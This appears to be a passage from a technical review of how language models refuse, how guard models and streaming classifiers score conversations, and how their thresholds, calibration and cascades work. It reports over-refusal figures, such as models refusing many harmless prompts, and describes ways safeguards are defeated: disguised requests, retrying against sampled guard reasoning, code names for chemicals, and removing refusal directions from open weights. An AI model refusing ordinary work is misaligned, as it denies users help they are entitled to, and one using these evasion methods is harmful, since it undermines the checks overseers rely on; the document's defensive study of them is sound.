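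The abstract reports that attacks succeeded 0 to 0.7% of the time, which leaves out the worst results. The average across all the attack tests was about 2.2%, still far below the original model's 24.1%. In one test, attacks that appended extra text to the requests succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a version of the model with ordinary fine-tuning. The new module also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36.1% to 24.0%. Feng and colleagues think narrow training data caused much of the over-refusal and loss of ability, but they tried only this one small model.

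### When a reasoning model settles on refusing

Reading the refusal decision at the start of a response is useful only if the decision is mostly settled by then. Reasoning models could in principle change it while thinking. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tests whether they do, using Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

Researchers trained a probe that used the activations at the first thinking token to predict whether the final response would be a refusal. Four guard models voted on whether each response was a refusal. The probe scored a request that ended in refusal higher than one that ended in an answer 84 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers, was 76 to 88%. A probe that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so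 the predictive information was in the activations.

Predicting an outcome doesn't prove that it is fixed, so they ran a second experiment. For each prompt, they sampled eight thinking traces, cut each one off at several points, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured the remaining variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight responses. This value is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. After the first 20% of the thinking, the average was below 0.2. If every cut had the same q, that would mean a split of about 95 to 5, or more lopsided.

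This shows that responses from one cut agree with each other, but more thinking might still have changed them all together. A comparison with thinking switched off suggests that this is uncommon. Thinking changed the majority decision for 3 to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Ri and colleagues also looked for switches in the written reasoning between favouring refusal and favouring an answer. About three quarters of these switches came when at least 95% of sampled responses already made the same decision.

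Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, a probe's refusal score stayed high during the thinking, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, and the models complied. The two results may be compatible. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on what each model eventually did. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refusals of harmful requests and normal responses to ordinary conversation, so its high scores may partly reflect that the model recognised harm, not that it was about to refuse. Yin and colleagues also found little or no drop in better-aligned models, including versions of Phi and Qwen3.

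Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that the content of GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning can still switch it from complying to refusing, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that this seldom happens when the model reasons normally. All these models are moderately sized and have open weights, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

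### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can identify a request as harmful when asked and still carry it out. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabaszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports this in models without special safety measures. How often this happens depends on the requests. Yang and colleagues asked models to judge harmful prompts from a moderation dataset and, separately, to respond to them. For about 5% of the prompts, the model judged the request harmful but gave a harmful response.

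The gap is much larger with disguised requests. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 harmful requests hidden inside innocent-looking tasks. The model classified 84% of them as harmful when asked to judge them, but withstood only 8% when asked to respond. In a test of another disguise, Llama 3.1 8B classified every request as harmful but withstood 34%.

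*HARC* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B represent harmfulness and refusal separately in some layers, and found the same structure in five model families. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harmfulness signal is present.

A refusal token can therefore have a low probability even when the model has the information needed to refuse. Asking the model for a judgement first is one way to use that information. When Ding and colleagues added instructions to do this, the average success rate of seven jailbreak methods against Qwen fell from 67% to 1%, as measured by keyword matching. The average quality rating of Qwen's ordinary answers fell from 4.58 to 4.39 out of 5.

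Chrabaszcz and colleagues instead trained a light classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt, and they propose sending only the prompts it flags to a more cautious model. They report few false positives, but *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes for malicious input fail to generalise. The safety bit, for example, performs poorly on harmless prompts outside its training data.

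### What a threshold cannot change

Comparing the refusal token's probability with a fixed threshold removes the random draw, so an attacker gains nothing by resending the same request, apart from rare rounding differences. It can also help against rewording. The worst rewording that Angell and colleagues found gave Llama-3.1-8B a 28% chance of producing a harmful answer. If the other 72% of responses were refusals, a well-calibrated refusal token would have a probability of about 72%, and a 50% threshold would still block the request. But a wording that pushes the probability below the threshold will get an answer every time.

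Even a check that perfectly predicted the model's refusal decisions would make roughly the same errors as the model. On Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B complied 87% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B complied 27% of the time, but it also refused 45% of harmless prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a score that more reliably ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

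On a hosted service, only the developer can change the threshold, but anyone with the weights can suppress the refusal token or fix the safety bit at 1. Ordinary trained refusals are also easy to remove from open weights. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a single direction from OLMo-3's activations, the model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its moral judgements barely changed.

A developer can still train the model to refuse some requests even without the token, so that the switch isn't the only safeguard. The token's probability is then a lower bound on the chance of refusal. Safe Transformer kept a second safeguard of this kind from the model it was built on. With the bit fixed at 1, it still refused 39% of XSTest's harmful prompts, close to the original model's 42%.

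## Guard models: how a second model scores a conversation

A guard model scores a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange, but doesn't have to answer the request itself. A jailbreak that makes the chatbot more likely to comply therefore doesn't necessarily lower the guard's score. But the operator has to run a second model and accept its errors.

### From a written policy to a score

Meta released an early guard model, Llama Guard, in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: a policy, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The policy is a numbered list of categories, each with a description of what is and isn't allowed. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard labels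 the question safe and the answer unsafe, and gives the number of the category the answer violates, criminal planning.

The first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe", and each of these words is a single token for Llama Guard. The whole judgement therefore comes down to one next-token prediction. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the raw scores (logits) of the two tokens into a probability by applying softmax to those two alone:

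p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

If the logit is 1.0 for "safe" and 2.5 for "unsafe", the score is 12.18 / (2.72 + 12.18), or 0.82. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so a difference of 1.5 always gives 0.82 and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99. An operator would flag this exchange with a threshold of 0.8 but not with 0.9.

Software can also use only the word and not the score. If it takes the more probable of the two words, it applies a threshold of 0.5, even if nobody chose that number. If it samples the word at temperature 1, the guard in this example will write "safe" 18% of the time. Researchers often use the word alone. *RePolicy* (2026) compared guards and used logits only from Google's ShieldGemma. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that instead lets the operator set a threshold between 0 and 1 for each call.

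Qwen3Guard, a family of open guards with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, has three labels instead of two: safe, controversial and unsafe. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes how software uses pattern matching to extract the label from the guard's text, along with a category of harm and, for answers, whether the answer is a refusal. The operator treats "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers trained stricter and looser versions of the guard by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then labelled an example controversial if the two versions disagreed about it.

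The better mode depends on the policy the operator wants to enforce. On the Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode on each test set. An operator would need labelled examples from their own traffic to make the same choice.

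A guard that judges an answer also sees the question, which can bias its judgement. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The share of answers that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard, another open guard, and zero for ShieldGemma, which has separate input formats for judging prompts and answers. A guard with this weakness may block a good answer, such as one that steers the user towards something legal, because the question was unsafe.

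### Direct verdicts, written reasoning and new policies

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard are direct classifiers, which are fast because they give their verdict in the first few tokens. Large developers also run classifiers while the main model is still writing, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in the next section. The disadvantage of direct classifiers is that training fixes much of the policy in the guard's weights. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard keeps using its own categories even when its input contains a different policy.

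Inan and colleagues tried to train Llama Guard to apply whichever policy it was given. During training they removed random categories from the policy, and when they removed the category that an example violated, they changed the example's label to safe. They tested the guard on OpenAI's moderation set and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This area ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means the guard's scores better separate harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. Llama Guard achieved 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. OpenAI's moderation tool achieved 0.856.

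Other guards write out an argument before the verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses one of these, ARBITER, as the starting point for a faster guard. ARBITER writes the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful reading, and compares the two. On WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, its F1 score was 89.1, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, a direct classifier trained on the same dataset. The reasoning added almost nothing on familiar material, and it took over nine seconds per prompt when ARBITER processed prompts one at a time.

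Reasoning seems more useful when the policy is new. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guards with written reasoning did 3 to 4% better than those without it on tests with custom policies. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to work with such policies. The operator supplies a policy at run time, and the guard reasons from that text to a label. The operator can then change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the guard.

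OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the guard had to apply several policies at once, and an input counted as correct only if the labels for all the policies were correct. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, a guard that OpenAI uses internally. These figures look low because of the strict scoring. With five policies and independent errors, a guard that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get only about 47% of inputs entirely right.

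On ordinary chat moderation, the extra size and reasoning gain little. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 79.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, and 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 and 81.3 in loose mode. The comparison is rough because the guards had different policies and loose mode is Qwen3Guard's better mode on both sets. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs that guard in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

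A company with a stable policy and plenty of labelled examples probably wants a direct classifier. A company whose rules change every month, or that has just discovered a new kind of abuse, may prefer a guard that reasons, even though it costs more to run.

### Sampled reasoning makes the verdict random again

A guard that writes out its reasoning computes the probability of "unsafe" from both the conversation x and the reasoning r. If the software samples r, the score p(unsafe | x, r) can change between runs for the same x. A fixed threshold doesn't prevent this, because the software samples r before it compares the score with the threshold.

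Suppose 70% of the arguments a guard might write about some request lead to a score of 0.95, and the other 30% lead to 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the request 70% of the time. A user who sends it three times has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of getting it past the guard at least once. The main model may still refuse, but the guard has the same weakness to retries as a sampled refusal.

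The operator can sample several arguments and take a majority vote. With five arguments, the system in this example would flag the request 84% of the time, but it would use five times the compute. Averaging the scores instead would give about 0.70 over many samples, which is above the threshold, but the average of a few samples could still fall below it.

Greedy decoding takes less compute. The AdaGuard experiments used it for all guards that ran locally, including AdaGuard itself, which writes an analysis before its labels. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the operator gets only one argument, which may be one of the 30% that lead to the wrong score. Rounding differences can also matter more than they do for a one-token verdict, since a long argument has many points where two tokens are nearly tied. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't include measurements of how often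 the verdict changes between runs.

The written argument is useful to a human reviewer but may be inaccurate. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy it was given.

### LR-Guard: reasoning without writing

In October 2026, Islam and colleagues replaced ARBITER's written argument with a calculation inside the network. Their guard, LR-Guard, adds 32 special tokens after the prompt: 8 for the innocent reading, 8 for the harmful reading and 16 for the comparison. These tokens are fixed inputs rather than generated text, and the model processes them in one pass, using the activations at their positions as working space. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe", repeats the label and lists the phrases that made the prompt unsafe.

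LR-Guard is trained to imitate ARBITER's internal state. For each stage of the argument, training pulls LR-Guard's activations towards a summary of ARBITER's activations from when it wrote that stage. Training also uses the correct labels, and gives ARBITER less weight on examples that ARBITER got wrong.

The latent step involves no sampling, so the same prompt produces the same verdict probability apart from rounding. Verdicts are also much faster, taking 70 milliseconds instead of 9.4 seconds when the guards processed prompts one at a time, and 25 milliseconds per prompt instead of 558 in batches of 50.

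LR-Guard and ARBITER are about equally accurate on XSTest. LR-Guard wrongly flagged 10 of the 250 harmless but alarming prompts (a false positive rate of 4.0%), and ARBITER wrongly flagged 12 (4.8%). LR-Guard missed 9 of the 200 harmful prompts, and ARBITER missed 6.

The false positive rate varies far more between test sets. These are the results for the version trained on WildGuardMix.

| Test set | False positive rate | False negative rate |
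|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| ToxicChat | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 40.1% | 6.0% |

LR-Guard flagged about 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 40% of those in AEGIS 2.0. An operator who looked only at XSTest would miss this difference. Some of it probably comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. Even a version of LR-Guard trained on AEGIS 2.0 flagged 16% of that set's harmless prompts.

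On request, LR-Guard can also write out an argument after it gives its verdict, using a separate set of trained weights. The argument has no effect on the verdict. One annotator checked 100 of these arguments and found that 72 preserved all three stages of ARBITER's reasoning. Another finding was that 15 had a different conclusion from the verdict they were supposed to explain, which makes the arguments a doubtful basis for telling users why the system blocked their requests.

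### Calibration and confident errors

A guard is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Confidence here is the probability the guard assigns to the label it chose, so a score of 0.05 for "unsafe" is a "safe" verdict with 95% confidence.

Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Researchers sort the verdicts into M groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

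ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m and N is the total. Take 100 invented verdicts. A guard gives 60 of them with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of these (80%) are correct. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 26 (65%) are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models in 2024 and found that several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, including many that were wrong. A guard could be accurate and still poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 but a calibration error of 0.349.

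In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published LLaDA-Guard, which computes its score in a different way. A direct classifier reads the text and predicts the label. LLaDA-Guard assumes a label and measures how well it can predict the text. It hides a random 15% of the tokens and estimates their probability, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

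s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and the guard flags the text if s is above zero. The idea is that the model has to account for all of the text, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence. The results below compare it with the largest Qwen3Guard. The calibration figures are averages over seven test sets, and the next two rows are averages over six.

| | LLaDA-Guard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
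|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.088 | 0.138 |
| F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 | 84.9 | 82.8 |
| Area under precision-recall curve (× 100) | 92.7 | 94.1 |
| Harmless but alarming prompts flagged (PHTest) | 12.1% | 19.8% |

LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated than Qwen3Guard, which made considerably more errors with over 90% confidence. But Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. More than half of the difference in calibration error comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, where Qwen Team's results show that loose mode is much more accurate. A fairer choice of mode might reduce the difference. Qwen3Guard also ranks text slightly better across all thresholds, so an operator who can tune the threshold may do at least as well with it.

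By default, LLaDA-Guard averages over three random choices of hidden tokens for each label, which takes more computation than predicting one verdict token. Because the choices are random, the operator has to fix the seed to get a repeatable score.

Confident errors matter because adjusting the threshold can correct only errors with scores near it. Suppose a guard gives a harmless question about killing mosquitoes a score of 0.55. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 lets the question through and affects only the few other exchanges with scores in between. If the score is 0.98, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.98, which would also let through every harmful exchange with a lower score. A harmful request that scores 0.01 is just as hard to catch. A cascade that sends only doubtful cases to a more computationally intensive check would never send this request to it.

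Recalibrating the scores doesn't solve this. Temperature scaling, a standard method that Liu and colleagues found useful for judging answers, divides both logits by a constant. Dividing by 2 turns a score of 0.98 into 0.875, which is less overconfident. But the order of the scores stays the same, so any harmful exchange that scored below the mosquito question still does.

Calibration also depends on how common harmful requests are. LLaDA-Guard's rule assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally likely, so a score equivalent to 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is unsafe. If only one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The operator therefore has to choose the cut-off using realistic traffic, as the section on thresholds explains.

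### Guards outside English

Most guards learn mainly from English examples, and some are nearly useless in other languages. Qwen Team tested several guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Guard | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
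| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were trained on multilingual data, and in strict mode Qwen3Guard scored only 4 points lower in Arabic than in English. Switching to loose mode lowered its score by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic, apparently because it labels many harmful Arabic prompts "controversial" where it would label English ones "unsafe". An operator who chose a mode using English data could get a much weaker check in Arabic without noticing.

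In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 with five Arabic-capable models in August 2026. They used 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written prompts, and ran each model before and after fine-tuning it on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals. Without the guard, the original models refused 70 to 86% of the harmful prompts and the fine-tuned ones refused 90 to 93%. The table shows how many percentage points each refusal rate changed with the guard.

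| Model | Original, harmless prompts | Original, harmful prompts | Fine-tuned, harmless prompts | Fine-tuned, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −3.1 |
| Fanar 9B | −23.4 | +7.5 | +8.0 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | +3.4 | +2.1 | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.5 | +1.7 | −7.8 | −10.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.6 | +1.7 | −7.0 | −5.5 |

For four of the original models, the guard raised refusals of harmful prompts by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. Llama Guard 3 does not officially support Arabic, so the small benefit is not surprising. The other results are harder to interpret, because a guard that only blocks can add refusals but can't remove them. With the guard, four of the five fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful prompts, and the original Fanar went from refusing 29% of harmless prompts to 5%. Zbib and colleagues don't explain how they connected the guard to the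 models. The guard may have done something other than block, or the refusal counts may have missed some of its blocks. Either way, the table is poor evidence of how well Llama Guard 3 recognises harm in Arabic.

Zbib and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard, but to recognise refusals rather than harm. It matched human labels on 88.7% of the 300 responses they checked. Its accuracy was between 87.5% and 95% on standard Arabic, two dialects and misspelt text, but 77.5% on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. Arabizi was also hard for the two human annotators, who agreed on only 75% of those responses before settling their differences. Aya Expanse 32B, a general multilingual model, did better on Arabizi than Qwen3Guard, with 87.5% accuracy.

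## Checks that run during generation in large deployments

A company that serves millions of conversations has to check all of them, although nearly all are harmless, and stop a harmful answer before the user has read much of it. A large guard model that waits for the finished answer acts too late, and running it on all traffic takes a lot of compute. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published an account of how they address these problems with some form of cascade, in which a check that needs little compute covers all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

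### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the earliest of these accounts, describes two guard models, one for prompts and one for answers. Their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and disallowed kinds of content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many prompts and answers of each kind. Anthropic then varies them by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the constitution and generate new training data.

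Anthropic first tested a prototype by paying outsiders to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

A revised version was more practical. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Claude's trained refusals alone had therefore stopped only 14% of these prompts, though Anthropic had deliberately included many of the most effective attacks. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation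 required by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. By the end of the week four participants had, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to attack than a real product because an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

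### Judging the answer together with the question

The output classifier in this design received only the answer. If a user persuades the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", the answer may look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then updates the score after each batch of answer tokens, using the whole conversation. The server stores its calculations for earlier text, so each update requires new computation only for the new tokens.

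The change needed no new training method. Cunningham and colleagues applied their input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, directly to whole exchanges. This classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the system cost 50% more to run.

Lek and colleagues found that some guard models are more likely to flag a safe answer when their input includes an unsafe question. This doesn't seem to have raised the exchange classifier's overall refusal rate, which was 0.038% of production requests, compared with 0.073% for Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design.

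### Running the large classifier on a tenth of the traffic

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. The new second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first stage was about a third of its size and cost. The first stage sends the exchanges it flags to the second stage instead of refusing them, so it can have a false positive rate that would be too high for a check that blocks. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

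If a full run of the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the average exchange uses about 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, which runs on 10% of exchanges, or 0.43 in total. The first stage uses less compute per run but accounts for 77% of the total because it runs on every exchange, so any large further saving had to come from there. Altogether, the system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. More efficient software and the newer model cut the second-stage classifier's compute to a third, so the cascade itself contributed the smaller part of the saving.

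### Training a probe on unfinished answers

A probe is an attractive first stage because the guarded model has already computed the activations it needs. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe joins the activations from all layers at token t into one long list of numbers ψₜ and computes

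zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where training sets the weights W and the constant b. The score zₜ is a logit, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, 3 means 95% and −4 means 2%.

Training the probe is difficult because it has to give a score after every token, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. For example, two conversations might begin with the same paragraph on the history of chemical weapons, after which one gives instructions for making them and the other discusses the treaty that bans them. The probe must give the shared paragraph the same scores in both because the text is identical, but one conversation is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If training counts every token equally, the best compromise is a probability of harm of about 50% throughout the paragraph. A threshold low enough to catch many attacks might then block history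 essays in their first lines. The paragraph should instead get a low score, which the probe can raise if instructions follow.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to achieve this. They first smooth the logits, replacing each with the average z̄ₜ of the last 16, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They then weight each position's contribution to the training loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce):

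wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ × ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

Here y is the label of the whole exchange, and ℓ is the cross-entropy penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The table shows this calculation for an invented exchange with four positions.

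| Position | Smoothed logit | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Background | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Turn to practical details | −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Apparent instructions | 3 | 0.996 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Loss with equal weights | | | 2.78 | 0.78 |
| Loss with softmax weights | | | 0.06 | 3.04 |

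With this weighting, if the exchange is harmful, the low scores on its innocent opening add almost nothing to the probe's loss. If it is harmless, the one false alarm adds about four times as much as it would with equal weights. This suits a streaming check, where a single flag ends the answer. The probe can't reduce its loss by scoring everything low, because the weights always add up to 1, so a harmful exchange with a logit of −4 at every position would have a loss of 4.02.

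In tests on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most. Using every layer also helped, and attacks then succeeded about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The running system uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and lets the server store one number instead of the last 16 scores.

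The probe's errors also differed from those of the external classifiers. Two external classifiers ranked attacks in a similar order, while the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier therefore worked better than averaging the two external classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues tuned each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and Haiku.

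### One exchange through the finished system

The final system uses the probe as its first stage. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system escalates an exchange when the probe's logit is above −1 and blocks it when the final score is above 0 (these thresholds and the scores below are invented). A student asks why nerve agents are so much more toxic than the pesticides they resemble. Claude's first paragraph is about the history of pesticides, and the probe's moving average stays near −5, so the external classifier doesn't run. In the second paragraph, Claude explains which enzyme both kinds of chemical disable. The average rises to 0.5, and the system sends the question and the partial answer to the classifier, which returns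 −3 because the exchange is ordinary toxicology. The final score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × (−3), or about −1.1, so the answer continues and the probe keeps scoring it.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's question on toxicity | 0.5 | −3 | −1.1 | Continues |
| Synthesis steps with code names for the chemicals | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Blocked |
| Translation of a report on a chemical attack | 4 | −2 | 1.3 | Blocked |
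| Attack that the probe fails to notice | −2 | Not run | None | Continues |

In the third case, the classifier rates the exchange as harmless, but the probe's confidence is high enough to outweigh that rating. In the fourth, the larger classifier never receives the exchange, so it can't correct the probe's mistake.

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a check scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so about one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a flag. Because the first stage uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic goes to a Haiku-sized classifier, the average exchange takes about 0.055 units of compute, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

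### How strong the evidence for the new system is

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs by how many high-risk vulnerabilities paid red-teamers found. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Cascade of two classifiers | Probe, then probe and classifier |
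|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost relative to the first design | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Production requests refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |

The cost saving is large and well supported. The new system's overhead is 3.5% of the old system's overhead, not 3.5% of the cost of running Claude. If the old overhead was 23.7%, as in the first study, the new one is about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

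The final design's improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic describes, which compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the first study. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first design refused 0.073% of production requests, so the drop from that version is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system flagged correctly, so its false positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%.

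The evidence on robustness is limited because vulnerabilities are rare. If the final system had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the first design, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, they would reveal one or none 48% of the time, so there is no real evidence that the final system is safer than that cascade. The real uncertainty is greater, because these calculations treat queries as independent, while a red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by giving participants example questions with the grading criteria and paying more for universal attacks, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find.

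No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to discover. The bounty programme had not found a full universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes and million-token prompts

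Chatbots now accept prompts as long as several books, and a harmful request may take up only one line. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the usual probes fail on such prompts. They focused on cyberattack requests, which are hard for any check to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the user's input, so unlike Anthropic's, they don't check the answer as the model generates it.

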